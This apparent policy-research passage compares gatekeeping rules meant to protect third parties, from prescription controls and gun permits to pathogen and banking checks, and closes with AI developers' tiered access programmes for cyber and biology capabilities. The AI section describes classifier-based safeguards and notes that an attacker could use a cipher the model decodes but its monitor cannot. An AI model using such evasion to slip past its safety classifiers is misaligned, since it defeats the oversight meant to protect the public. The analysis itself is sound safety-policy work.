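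Overdose deaths are also a poor measure of third-party harm, since the person who dies is the one who took the drug, though that person may not have been the patient. Powell, Pacula and Taylor (2020), in *How increasing medical access to opioids contributes to the opioid epidemic*, studied what happened when Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, began to cover prescription drugs. They estimated that a 10% increase in the medical supply of opioids led to 7.1% more opioid deaths among people who were not eligible for Medicare. Many of the extra pills evidently reached people who had no prescription for them.

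The most direct evidence on third parties concerns crime. *The Effect of Opioids on Crime* (Sim, 2021) compared the same two groups of states using police data from 1990 to 2016. After OxyContin arrived, violent crime was 25% higher and property crime 12% higher in the non-triplicate states than the comparison with triplicate states would predict. This evidence is weaker than the overdose results because crime trends already differed between the two groups before 1996, although Sim got similar results with methods designed to allow for this. Arrests of black people rose in the non-triplicate states relative to the others, but arrests of white people did not, which is puzzling because the opioid epidemic hit white Americans particularly hard.

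The forms also made it harder for legitimate patients to get Schedule II opioids. In 2001, only 57.6% of California's doctors had requested the forms, so the rest could not prescribe these drugs. Some people in severe pain probably went without adequate treatment, but neither study measured how many.

### Pseudoephedrine and methamphetamine laboratories

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but it is also the main ingredient in methamphetamine made in small illegal laboratories. These laboratories can explode, and they leave toxic waste in homes where children live. In 2004, US police forces reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents, including discoveries of abandoned equipment and dump sites.

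States and then Congress responded by moving the medicine behind the pharmacy counter, limiting how much each customer could buy and requiring identification. Incidents fell until 2007 and then rose again. Makers of the drug had found a simpler way to make small batches, and they recruited groups of people who each bought the legal amount at several shops. Electronic tracking of sales did not stop this, because each buyer stayed under the limit or used false identification.

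Oregon made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. According to Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*, meth incidents fell from 232 in 2005 to 11 in 2011 in Oregon, and from 960 in 2009 to 321 in 2011 in Mississippi. Oregon's count had already fallen from 632 in 2004 to 232 in 2005, before its rule took effect.

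*Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that incidents also fell steeply in nearby states that did not require a prescription. Between 2005 and 2011, they fell by 94% in Washington and 95% in Oregon. Between 2009 and 2011, they fell by 67% in Mississippi, compared with 54% in Arkansas and 57% in Louisiana. Part of the 2011 drop may reflect less reporting, because the DEA ran out of money to clean up laboratories for much of that year and local police then had less reason to report them.

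GAO still concluded that the rule appeared to help. After adjusting for factors such as policing and distance from Mexico, it estimated that Oregon's law reduced incidents by over 90%. Two other studies from 2012 had not found such an effect. Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015) called the link between the laws and the decline spurious, arguing that cheap, high-quality methamphetamine from Mexico may have put small producers out of business throughout the region. Missouri provides some evidence that prescription rules help. In 2011, incidents rose by 7% statewide but fell by nearly half in the part of the state that had most of the towns and counties with a local prescription rule.

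Carnevale Associates also point out that methamphetamine remained plentiful and that deaths from it rose in Oregon. That counts against the prescription rule as a way to reduce drug use, but it matters less for the neighbours and children of people who make the drug, because a user who switches to imported methamphetamine no longer has a laboratory at home. Mississippi officials reported that the number of children endangered by drugs fell by 81% in the rule's first year, though part of the fall may be due to whatever also reduced the number of laboratories in neighbouring states.

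Some people got around the rule by crossing a state line. From October 2011 to August 2012, people with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases of pseudoephedrine in neighbouring states. Arkansas and Alabama then restricted purchases by people from Mississippi. Very few people seem to have deceived doctors to get the drug, and investigators in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no laboratory that had used pseudoephedrine obtained on prescription.

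The rule also affected people with colds. Mississippi's sales fell from about 749,000 packages in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and nobody knows how many of the lost sales were to legitimate users. Citeline's *Pseudoephedrine Tide Turns* reports that Mississippi later repealed the requirement and made retailers join an electronic tracking system instead. Oregon repealed its rule in 2021.

### Why some rules worked better

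| Rule | Outsiders at risk | Can someone check the condition for supply? | Record | Ways around the rule | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide programme | Fetus | Yes, with a pregnancy test | Central register | Few | Very few exposures, but few patients could become pregnant |
| iPLEDGE | Fetus | Pregnancy yes, contraception no | Central register | Inaccurate answers, later falsified home tests | Little clear gain over weaker programmes |
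| Antibiotic enforcement | People infected later | Often not in a short visit | Copy at the pharmacy | Doctors beside pharmacies, lax sellers | Sales down 12–17%, effect on resistance unknown |
| Triplicate opioid forms | Crime victims, people who got diverted pills | Hardly, since pain is subjective | Copy to the state | Opioids outside Schedule II | Much less OxyContin and probably fewer deaths |
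| Prescription-only pseudoephedrine | Children and neighbours | Hardly, since a cold is easy to fake | Prescription | Shops in other states | Fewer laboratories, but nearly as large a fall next door |

Five cases are too few to separate the effect of each feature. A visible victim seems to help, because a doctor can discuss a possible pregnancy with the patient but can't picture the person who will catch a resistant infection in ten years. It is also harder for a patient to persuade a doctor when a laboratory can test for the condition than when the evidence is a description of pain. A lack of substitutes matters a great deal too, since a strict rule in Mississippi is much less useful if the same medicine is on sale in Louisiana.

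The opioid case suggests that a record can work even when the professional's judgment is unreliable. Triplicate forms made prescribing more trouble and let the state see who was prescribing, though they didn't make doctors better at detecting a patient who planned to sell the pills. The pseudoephedrine rule may have worked similarly, because a person recruited to buy one packet for a methamphetamine maker would probably not sit in a waiting room to get it. But inconvenience also deters people with a good reason to want the drug.

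### What doctors owe to outsiders

The best-known American case on a clinician's duty to outsiders is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

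The duty has narrow limits. In 1980 the same court refused to extend it to a threat against no particular person, and California later passed a law limiting therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Texas's highest court declined to adopt a duty to warn. Such a duty may also do harm, because patients who expect their therapist to report them may keep quiet, and therapists may avoid dangerous patients. Griffin Edwards, an economist, estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by about 5%. The estimate comes from comparing states that differ in many other ways.

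*Coombes v. Florio* (2007) involved more ordinary prescribing. A Massachusetts doctor prescribed several drugs to a 75-year-old man who then lost consciousness while driving and killed a ten-year-old boy on the pavement. The boy's mother alleged that the doctor had not warned the patient that the drugs could make driving dangerous. The state's highest court let the suit go ahead because a driver's sedation foreseeably endangers other people on the road.

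This duty requires the doctor only to warn the patient, not to refuse the prescription, contact the police or find the people at risk. In 2013 the same court declined to extend it to a doctor whose patient had crashed because of an illness rather than any treatment. Rulings in other states vary. Utah's highest court has held that prescribers owe outsiders a duty of care, while the highest court in Illinois rejected a claim by a passenger injured after a patient left hospital on medication and drove.

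Neither kind of duty would help someone infected with resistant bacteria, because they couldn't show which prescription produced the resistance and no doctor could have identified them in advance. The law therefore gives doctors the weakest reason to protect outsiders from resistant bacteria, which probably harm the most outsiders.

### Kraakman's conditions

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions under which it makes sense to hold gatekeepers legally responsible for preventing other people's misconduct. Penalties on the wrongdoers must be inadequate, and the gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to act. The gatekeepers must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives they have. Finally, legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable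 cost.

Penalties were clearly inadequate against methamphetamine laboratories, since Congress had increased them for years before it restricted pharmacy sales. The condition that penalties be inadequate fits antibiotics less neatly, because taking an unnecessary antibiotic is not an offence to be punished. Each unnecessary use does a small harm that adds up across millions of people.

iPLEDGE, a mandatory programme, may have added so little because dermatologists already had strong reasons to prevent birth defects, including concern for the patient and fear of a lawsuit. A Mexican doctor employed beside a pharmacy instead has an incentive to approve the sale, so legal pressure is more necessary there. Requiring a prescription without reviewing what the doctor prescribes doesn't create that pressure.

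The main weakness of the pseudoephedrine rules is that wrongdoers have alternatives, and this also limited later controls on opioids. When Purdue replaced OxyContin in 2010 with a version that was harder to abuse, some users switched to heroin. Heroin deaths then rose faster in states where OxyContin had been more common. A doctor who refuses to prescribe a drug can't stop the patient from buying a different one from a dealer.

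The triplicate forms come closest to meeting the condition about detection. The state could cheaply collect a copy of each prescription, and doctors knew that somebody might read it. But the doctors who never ordered the forms avoided all legal risk by refusing Schedule II opioids to every patient, including those in real pain. For antibiotics, a regulator can count how often each doctor prescribes but usually can't tell which coughs were bacterial.

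## What have licences and buyer checks achieved in other sectors?

Licences and checks for drivers, gun buyers and people who handle dangerous pathogens exist largely to protect everyone else, unlike prescription rules, so they are a better test of whether restricting who may use a product makes non-users safer. The evidence is best for guns, because US states have changed their laws at different times and researchers can compare them, and there is hardly any evidence for explosive chemicals.

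| Control | What a person has to show | Who checks | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun permit (some US states) | Identity, a clean record, often fingerprints and sometimes training | State or local police | Expiry, or revocation after a conviction or court order |
| Background check without a permit | Identity and a clean record on the day of purchase | Dealer, using government databases | Nothing to revoke, so police have to recover the gun |
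| Graduated driving licence | Age, supervised practice and a pass in the tests | Licensing authority | Suspension or revocation for offences |
| Compulsory motor insurance | A policy that pays for injuries to others | Insurer, police and vehicle registry | The policy lapses |
| Restricted-use pesticide (US) | Competence, through an exam or approved training | State agency, then the dealer | Expiry, or revocation for misuse |
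| Explosives precursor (EU) | A trade that needs the chemical, or a licence | Seller, or a national authority | Revocation if the holder stops meeting the conditions |
| Select agent (US) | A registered laboratory, a legitimate need and security clearance | Federal health or agriculture officials, with the FBI | Loss of registration or clearance |
| Bank account | Identity, and sometimes the source of the money | Bank | The bank closes the account |

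### Permits to buy a gun

In the United States, a licensed gun dealer has to run a background check on each buyer. The FBI's system usually returns a result within minutes, but if there is none after three business days, the dealer can complete the sale. Federal law does not require private sellers to run checks, though some states do. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter system. In eight states and the District of Columbia, people who wanted a handgun first had to apply to the police for a permit, whoever was selling the gun. The police searched local, state and federal records, and often took fingerprints.

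Connecticut adopted a permit law in 1995. To estimate what would have happened without it, Rudolph and colleagues (2015) built a "synthetic Connecticut", a weighted average of other states that had tracked Connecticut's gun homicide rate before the law. Over the next ten years, the real Connecticut had 40% fewer gun homicides than the synthetic one. *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, used data up to 2017 and estimated a smaller reduction, 27.8%.

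Critics objected to the comparison in the 2015 study. The magazine Reason pointed out that Rhode Island made up 72% of the synthetic state, and that gun murders also fell in most states that had passed no such law. VerBruggen (2015) argued in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?* that an odd spike in Rhode Island's crime drove the result. Rudolph and colleagues also ran an unweighted comparison, which showed a smaller fall. So the direction of the result doesn't depend entirely on Rhode Island, but the 40% estimate probably does. Connecticut had also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun and required safety training, so the permit may not account for the whole fall.

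Missouri repealed its gun permit law in 2007. McCourt and colleagues estimated that gun homicides were 47.3% higher afterwards than they would otherwise have been. But they also estimated an 18.1% rise in homicides without guns, which the repeal should not have caused. If the cause of that rise increased gun homicides by the same proportion, the repeal would account for an increase of about 25%. Missouri also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence in 2007, which could have contributed.

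Doucette and colleagues estimated that hospital admissions for gun injuries rose by 35.7% after Missouri repealed its permit law and fell by 32.3% after Maryland adopted one in 2013. They found no clear change in Michigan, which had dropped its permit requirement only for purchases from licensed dealers.

Maryland is the most useful of these cases because its later law added a permit to an existing background check. The state had extended checks to private handgun sales in 1996, and McCourt and colleagues found no consistent effect of that extension on deaths. However, the hospital data cover only three years after the permit law, and homicides in Baltimore, the state's largest city, rose by more than half in 2015. A fall in hospital admissions is hard to interpret when more victims may be dying before they reach a hospital.

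### Background checks without a permit

California extended background checks to private gun sales in 1991, and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from having guns. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, summarise a study that compared California with a weighted average drawn from 32 other states up to 2000. The study found no significant change in gun homicides or suicides. Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026), in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, examined five states that made similar changes between 2013 and 2018. They chose gun robberies and assaults because these are more common than killings, and again found no clear effect.

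These results don't rule out a useful effect. In the second study, the uncertainty range for gun robberies was from about 10 fewer to 8 more a year per 100,000 people. The usual rate was around 30, so a fall of nearly a third could have gone undetected.

The laws may also have changed less than they appeared to. In Colorado and Washington, researchers detected no rise in the number of checks after the new rules took effect. A national survey in 2019 found that 22% of gun owners in states requiring universal checks had got their latest gun without one. Checks on private sales might work if more people complied, but the studies can only measure the laws as people obeyed them.

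*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) analysed universal background checks and permit laws together in 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Permit laws were associated with 18.3% fewer gun homicides (plausible range 1.9% to 32%), while universal checks alone were not associated with a reduction. Permit laws had no clear association with homicides committed without guns, which suggests that a general fall in violence does not explain the result. But Siegel acknowledges that states may be more likely to pass permit laws when their gun homicides are already low or falling.

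Researchers disagree about which states count as permit states and which as check states. Siegel classes California as a permit state in 2022, presumably because buyers there now need a safety certificate, but Doucette and colleagues leave it off their list. California's earlier null result came from a period when the state did not require a certificate for most guns.

RAND, a research organisation, spent ten years reviewing American gun policy. Its final report (RAND, 2026) covered 207 studies and expressed "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce homicides. But according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND rates the evidence on permits and homicide as "limited". It gives a higher rating, "moderate", to the evidence that dealers' checks on buyers reduce gun homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides.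 County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* rates the evidence for permits as "strong".

RAND's labels mostly reflect how many sound studies agree, and are a poor guide to the size of an effect. Only Connecticut and Maryland have adopted permit laws in the past 30 years and kept them, so there would be little evidence even if permits worked very well. The field is also small: Degli Esposti and colleagues noted that one academic had co-written seven of the 17 studies that used synthetic controls. But some of the researchers who found benefits from permits have also published null results for background checks, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they hoped to find. Permits probably reduce gun homicides, but by less than the original Connecticut estimate. Whether they do more than a well-enforced background check is less certain than much of this literature implies.

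### Young drivers and compulsory insurance

Teenagers crash far more often than older drivers, and much of the harm falls on other people. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that in US crashes involving teenage drivers in 2013, about two-thirds of the people killed or injured were people other than the teenage driver. That figure includes the teenage drivers' own passengers, who chose to ride with them.

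Under graduated licensing, new drivers first drive with a supervising adult, then alone but not late at night or with several teenage passengers, and finally with a full licence. Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of these programmes for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2011 and found that crash rates among young drivers fell wherever researchers had measured them. The median fall in crashes per 16-year-old in the population was about 15% in the first year. Part of this fall came from 16-year-olds driving less, which protects pedestrians just as safer driving does.

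Later crashes may offset part of the gain. Masten and colleagues (2011) compared US states between 1986 and 2007 and found that the strictest graduated licensing programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. They found no clear change across all drivers aged 16 to 19. In most states the rules stop applying at 18, so one explanation is that teenagers wait until then to get a licence and start driving alone with little practice. New Jersey applies its programme to new drivers under 21, which makes waiting less attractive.

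Taking away people's licences also often fails to stop them from driving, because they usually still have a car. American road-safety officials have long estimated that as many as three-quarters of suspended drivers keep driving.

Compulsory insurance is meant instead to deal with judgment-proof drivers, who can't pay the damages they owe. It also makes insurers gatekeepers of sorts, since a person who can't get affordable cover can't lawfully drive. But the Insurance Research Council estimated that about one in seven American drivers was uninsured in 2022, and many states require only $25,000 of cover for one person's injuries, which a short stay in intensive care can use up. Britain does more to protect victims, since its insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers.

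There is little sign that compulsory car insurance prevents crashes, and it may cause some. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) used changes in state laws between 1970 and 1998 to estimate the effect of insurance on road deaths. They found that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2%, which they attributed to moral hazard. That seems too large to take at face value, because it implies that a law that brought another 5% of drivers into insurance would raise deaths by about 10%. States that passed such laws may also have differed in other ways. Even if the true effect is zero, insurance compensates outsiders after an injury but doesn't make them less likely to be hit.

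### Pesticides and explosive chemicals

American law reserves the more hazardous pesticides for certified applicators and people they supervise. States run the exams and training, and applicators must recertify at least every five years. There seems to be no good estimate of how many injuries this prevents. In Lee and colleagues' study of pesticide drift, soil fumigants caused 45% of the illnesses, and many of those products were already restricted to certified applicators. Untrained people might have caused much more harm with the same chemicals, so this doesn't show that certification failed.

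Dicamba, a weedkiller, shows more clearly what certification can't do. Farmers began spraying new versions of it over genetically modified soybeans and cotton in 2017, and it drifted onto neighbours' crops. Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, estimated that it damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then restricted the products to certified applicators with special training, and in 2020 it added further limits on when and where they could spray. It still received about 3,500 reports of damage in 2021, covering more than a million acres of soybeans. Farmers were treating much more land by then, so the damage per treated acre had probably fallen. But dicamba can evaporate from a field hours after it is sprayed correctly. Better-trained applicators could reduce the drift, but stopping it would probably have required a different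 chemical or a ban.

The European Union's rules on explosives precursors, Regulation 2019/1148, are closer to a control on deliberate misuse. Since February 2021, members of the public have needed a licence to buy certain chemicals above set concentrations, and EU countries can choose not to offer one. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant has a legitimate need, a safer alternative, secure storage and a criminal record. Business buyers must prove their identity to the seller and state their trade and intended use. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

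It is very hard to tell how many attacks such rules prevent, because bombings are rare and a plotter can switch to a lorry or a knife. In one case in April 2015, under earlier German rules, staff at a hardware shop near Frankfurt told the police about a couple who had bought an unusual amount of hydrogen peroxide. Police found a pipe bomb in the couple's home and called off a cycling race that was due to pass nearby. A court later convicted the man of weapons and explosives offences but could not establish that he had planned an attack, so it is unclear whether the shop's report prevented one.

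How well a rule reserving a product for an occupation works depends on how well buyers' membership of that occupation is checked. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, had registered a farming business, which gave him a plausible reason to order several tonnes of fertiliser for his bomb. Customs had passed his name to the security service after he bought a small amount of another chemical from abroad, but the service did not follow it up. He also acquired his guns legally, and attended training at a pistol club to qualify for one of them.

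### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria by post from a supplier that trusted his fake laboratory letterhead. Congress responded the next year with rules on transferring dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the government calls "select agents". After someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people, Congress also restricted who could possess select agents, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts.

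A laboratory now has to register and accept inspections, and the FBI screens each person who will have access to the pathogen. The regulator is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Department of Agriculture or either of them, depending on the pathogen, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Nobody knows how many attacks these controls have prevented. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own research institute, who killed himself in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access. A criminal record check would not have excluded him, but a panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his psychiatric history should have. Laboratories holding the most dangerous agents must now assess whether their staff are suitable and keep watching for warning signs.

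The programme's harm to research is easier to see, though its size is disputable. A team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that each $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and three afterwards. That raises the cost of a paper from about $59,000 to $333,000. Casman put the increase at roughly fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola.

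Scientists told the team that they were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls, and that paperwork could double the time a project took. They had to record precise volumes even when moving drops between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army institute, said that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory had taken about a month in 1998 and now took six to nine months. The Army added its own rules to the federal ones, so the two laws did not cause all of that delay.

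The fivefold figure probably overstates the laws' effect. Government funding for biodefence rose greatly after the anthrax letters, and much of the new money went into buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which do not quickly produce papers. Research also takes years to publish, so a sudden rise in funding temporarily lowers the number of papers per dollar, whatever the rules. A field that grows this fast may also start funding weaker projects. A fairer test would use an unlisted pathogen whose funding had grown just as quickly. The same analysis found that more scientists were publishing on both pathogens after 2002 and that more organisations were working together, so the rules did not shut the field down.

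Slower research can also harm outsiders. *Pathogen Security* cites Casadevall and Relman's argument that restrictions on pathogens may delay work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to an attack. Casman's own suggestion was to cut the paperwork, which would save money without giving access to anyone new.

### Checks on bank customers

Banks in most countries must check who their customers are, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. These "know your customer" rules are meant to protect the victims of drug gangs, fraudsters and terrorists, and few of those victims have any connection with the bank. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year.

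Anti-money-laundering rules seem to take very little money from criminals. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU countries finally confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits. In a 2020 paper, Ronald Pol put the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%, and calculated that compliance cost more than a hundred times as much as authorities recovered. All these percentages depend on guesses about the total amount of criminal money, but nobody has produced a credible estimate in which the share is large.

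Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure. If a drug dealer has to pay a launderer 10% of the takings instead of 2%, the trade is less profitable even if the police seize nothing. Some people may never start a fraud because they have no safe way to collect the money. Banks' reports also help investigators, who can trace a payment to a suspect long after it went through. GAO estimated from a survey covering 2015 to 2018 that 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies had used the reports in their work.

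This is a reasonable objection to Pol's ratio, but it doesn't establish that the rules are worth their cost. Investigators would use almost any free source of evidence, and the survey can't show how many cases would have failed without this one. Nobody has measured the deterrent effect well. The costs are also uncertain. At 11 American banks that GAO examined, compliance cost between 0.4% and 2.4% of operating expenses in 2018, and the smaller banks generally spent a larger share. Those figures leave out the harm to customers who lost their accounts because a bank found them too much trouble to check.

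The evidence is better on whether gatekeepers follow the rules. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms worldwide that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Of the firms that replied, nearly half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Telling firms about the international rules did not make them more likely to comply. Like the Mexican doctors who worked beside pharmacies, these firms earn fees from the customers they are supposed to turn away. Large banks can have the same problem. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after launderers moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its branches, in one case by giving gift cards to staff.

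### Appearing in person, and going elsewhere

A record check works when dangerous people are already on a list and use their own names. It can't stop a first-time offender or someone who sends a friend with a clean record to buy for them. Charbonneau and colleagues note that such "straw purchases" are the second most common source of guns used in crime.

An in-person application makes it riskier to buy a gun for someone else. The buyer has to appear before a police officer and may have to give fingerprints, which is a lot to ask for a small payment. Siegel adds that permit checks use state records, which show restraining orders and violent misdemeanours better than the federal database does. Doucette and colleagues cite some direct evidence for this mechanism. In a survey of people familiar with Baltimore's underground gun market, 40% said guns had become harder to get after Maryland's permit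 law.

The trouble and delay of applying probably deter impulsive or hired buyers more than patient attackers. Breivik spent years preparing and was willing to complete the training. A licence is more reliable when it tests the behaviour that causes the harm, as a driving test does, because a bad driver can't easily fake an hour of good driving. An officer who interviews a gun buyer has no comparable test of intentions.

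Licences and buyer checks are less effective when people can get a similar product without them. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* reports that guns criminals use in strict states often come from more permissive ones, particularly those nearby. In its data from 2000 to 2019, permit laws were associated with fewer gun deaths both in the states that had them and in neighbouring states, so a state's gun laws may affect people's safety beyond its borders. Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control, describes how companies got around California's rules by selling nearly finished guns as kits, with no background check or serial number. The federal government began treating many of these kits as guns in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 2025.

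Access to pathogens used to be easier to control than access to guns, because an attacker had to get a sample from nature or from somebody who already had one. Laboratories can now build some viruses from synthetic DNA. The select agent rules cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that they apply only to whole genomes, not to shorter sequences that may also be dangerous. That leaves the company that makes the DNA to decide who can buy those sequences.

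## How do AI companies decide who may use a high-risk capability?

Like companies that make DNA, leading AI developers have to decide which customers to trust. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran programmes that gave approved users help unavailable to others, mostly in cybersecurity and biology. The companies wrote the entry rules themselves, although the US government took part in some decisions.

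### One request, three answers

Suppose an engineer wants to check that a patch fixes a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The surest test is to attack the patched software, so the engineer asks an AI model to write a program that exploits the flaw. A criminal looking for unpatched websites would make the same request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows responses to a request for an exploit at different levels of access. On an ordinary account, either a safeguard classifier flagged the chat or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. On an account that OpenAI had verified for security work, the model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI offered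 to a smaller group, wrote the live attack.

The user's message included the website's address but no proof that the user owned it, so the answer depended on what OpenAI already knew about the user and on the user's promise to attack only systems they had permission to test.

In a typical system, a classifier sorts the request by topic and danger. If the topic is restricted, the system checks what the account is allowed to do. It can then answer and keep a record, give a weaker answer, or refuse. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the system switches to a less capable model when safeguards catch a biology query to Claude Fable 5. The model may still refuse a user who has permission, because developers also train the model itself to turn down some requests.

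### Wybitul's framework

Wybitul proposes a general version of this system. Experts would break a dangerous activity into separate pieces of knowledge. For a dangerous pathogen, these might be how to obtain, grow and purify it, and how to operate the specialised equipment. The experts would judge how often each piece is used for harm and, on that basis, require an identity check or a certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user and leaves a trail for investigators. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. But some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

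The classifier would inspect the model's answer as well as the question. If it classified the answer as restricted with high confidence, the system would refuse and tell the user which check they would have to pass to get it. If the classification was uncertain, the system could let the model finish, then log and review the answer before sending it.

Classifiers have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they monitor. An attacker may be able to write in a cipher that the model can decode but the classifier can't. In 2025, Wybitul proposed storing restricted knowledge in a separate module inside the model, though the idea was still theoretical. Anyone who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge.

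To estimate how much trouble such checks would cause, Wybitul imagined a crude system that required verification for every question about the biology of pathogens. Anthropic had grouped 1 million anonymised conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans by topic. Wybitul selected topics containing word fragments such as "virus", "bacteria", "immune" and "genom", then dropped those with fragments such as "agric" and "nutri" to avoid false matches. The remaining topics made up 0.85% of the conversations, or about 8,500. A similar search for all biology gave 2.98%. For comparison, one of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

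The 0.85% is probably too high for pathogen questions alone, because the search terms also included "neuro" and "protei". It could be too low for AI use as a whole, because the data left out business accounts, which many professional biologists may use. It is also an average, and the check would affect some people much more than others. Most users would never encounter it, while a virologist might encounter it on the first day. The virologist would need to pass a simple identity check only once, but a certificate could take much longer to get.

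Wybitul points out that verification can benefit users without burdening them if a company asks for it only when it would otherwise refuse. It becomes a burden when the company starts to require it for answers it used to give without verification.

### Why favour defenders?

If a company keeps a model from everyone because it thinks the model is too dangerous for the public, attackers may still get similar help from an open-weight model, or by stealing a model or building their own. Defenders would then face better attacks without better tools. The policy of giving defenders earlier or fuller access than attackers is called "differential access", and its advocates describe three approaches.

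Under "promote access", a company spreads a low-risk capability as widely as it can and may pay defenders to adopt it. "Manage access" is for capabilities that could do more harm, so the company checks who its users are and monitors what they do. Under "deny by default", only a few vetted defenders get the capability. The choice depends on how much the model would help an attacker, how securely a defender can handle it, and how many other people rely on that defender.

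For third parties, the most important consideration is how much people rely on the organisation that would get access. If the maintainers of widely used software use an AI model to fix a flaw, they protect millions of people who have never heard of them or the model. But the organisations that people rely on are not always able to handle a powerful model. A small hospital, for example, may have no security staff. One proposal is for a tightly controlled team to test the hospital's systems with the model, without giving the hospital access to it.

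Any head start that defenders get from early access is also temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Anthropic's restricted model, and that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Early access protects outsiders only if defenders use that time to fix the flaws they find.

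### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first hand-picked the partners that could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 it announced that about 50 organisations had access under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and health-care organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

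Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools. It already had an application scheme for its less powerful models, the Cyber Verification Program, with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that in the summer of 2026 the US government ordered the company to suspend access to two models, then approved the return of one to some US organisations. In October, Anthropic gave the scheme three access tiers and added its Mythos models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as of early December.

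| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
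| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

Everyday tasks such as reviewing code or patching known flaws do not require the programme. An individual who wants Defense Access must show government photo identification and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its staff log in with a second factor, such as a code or a security key, and that at least every seven days it replaces the digital keys its software uses to reach Claude. From 15 December 2026, log-ins must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work.

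Red Team Access is for people who have the owner's permission to attack computer systems to find weaknesses. A testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. A small firm without one can qualify if it has been in business for a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work for a client.

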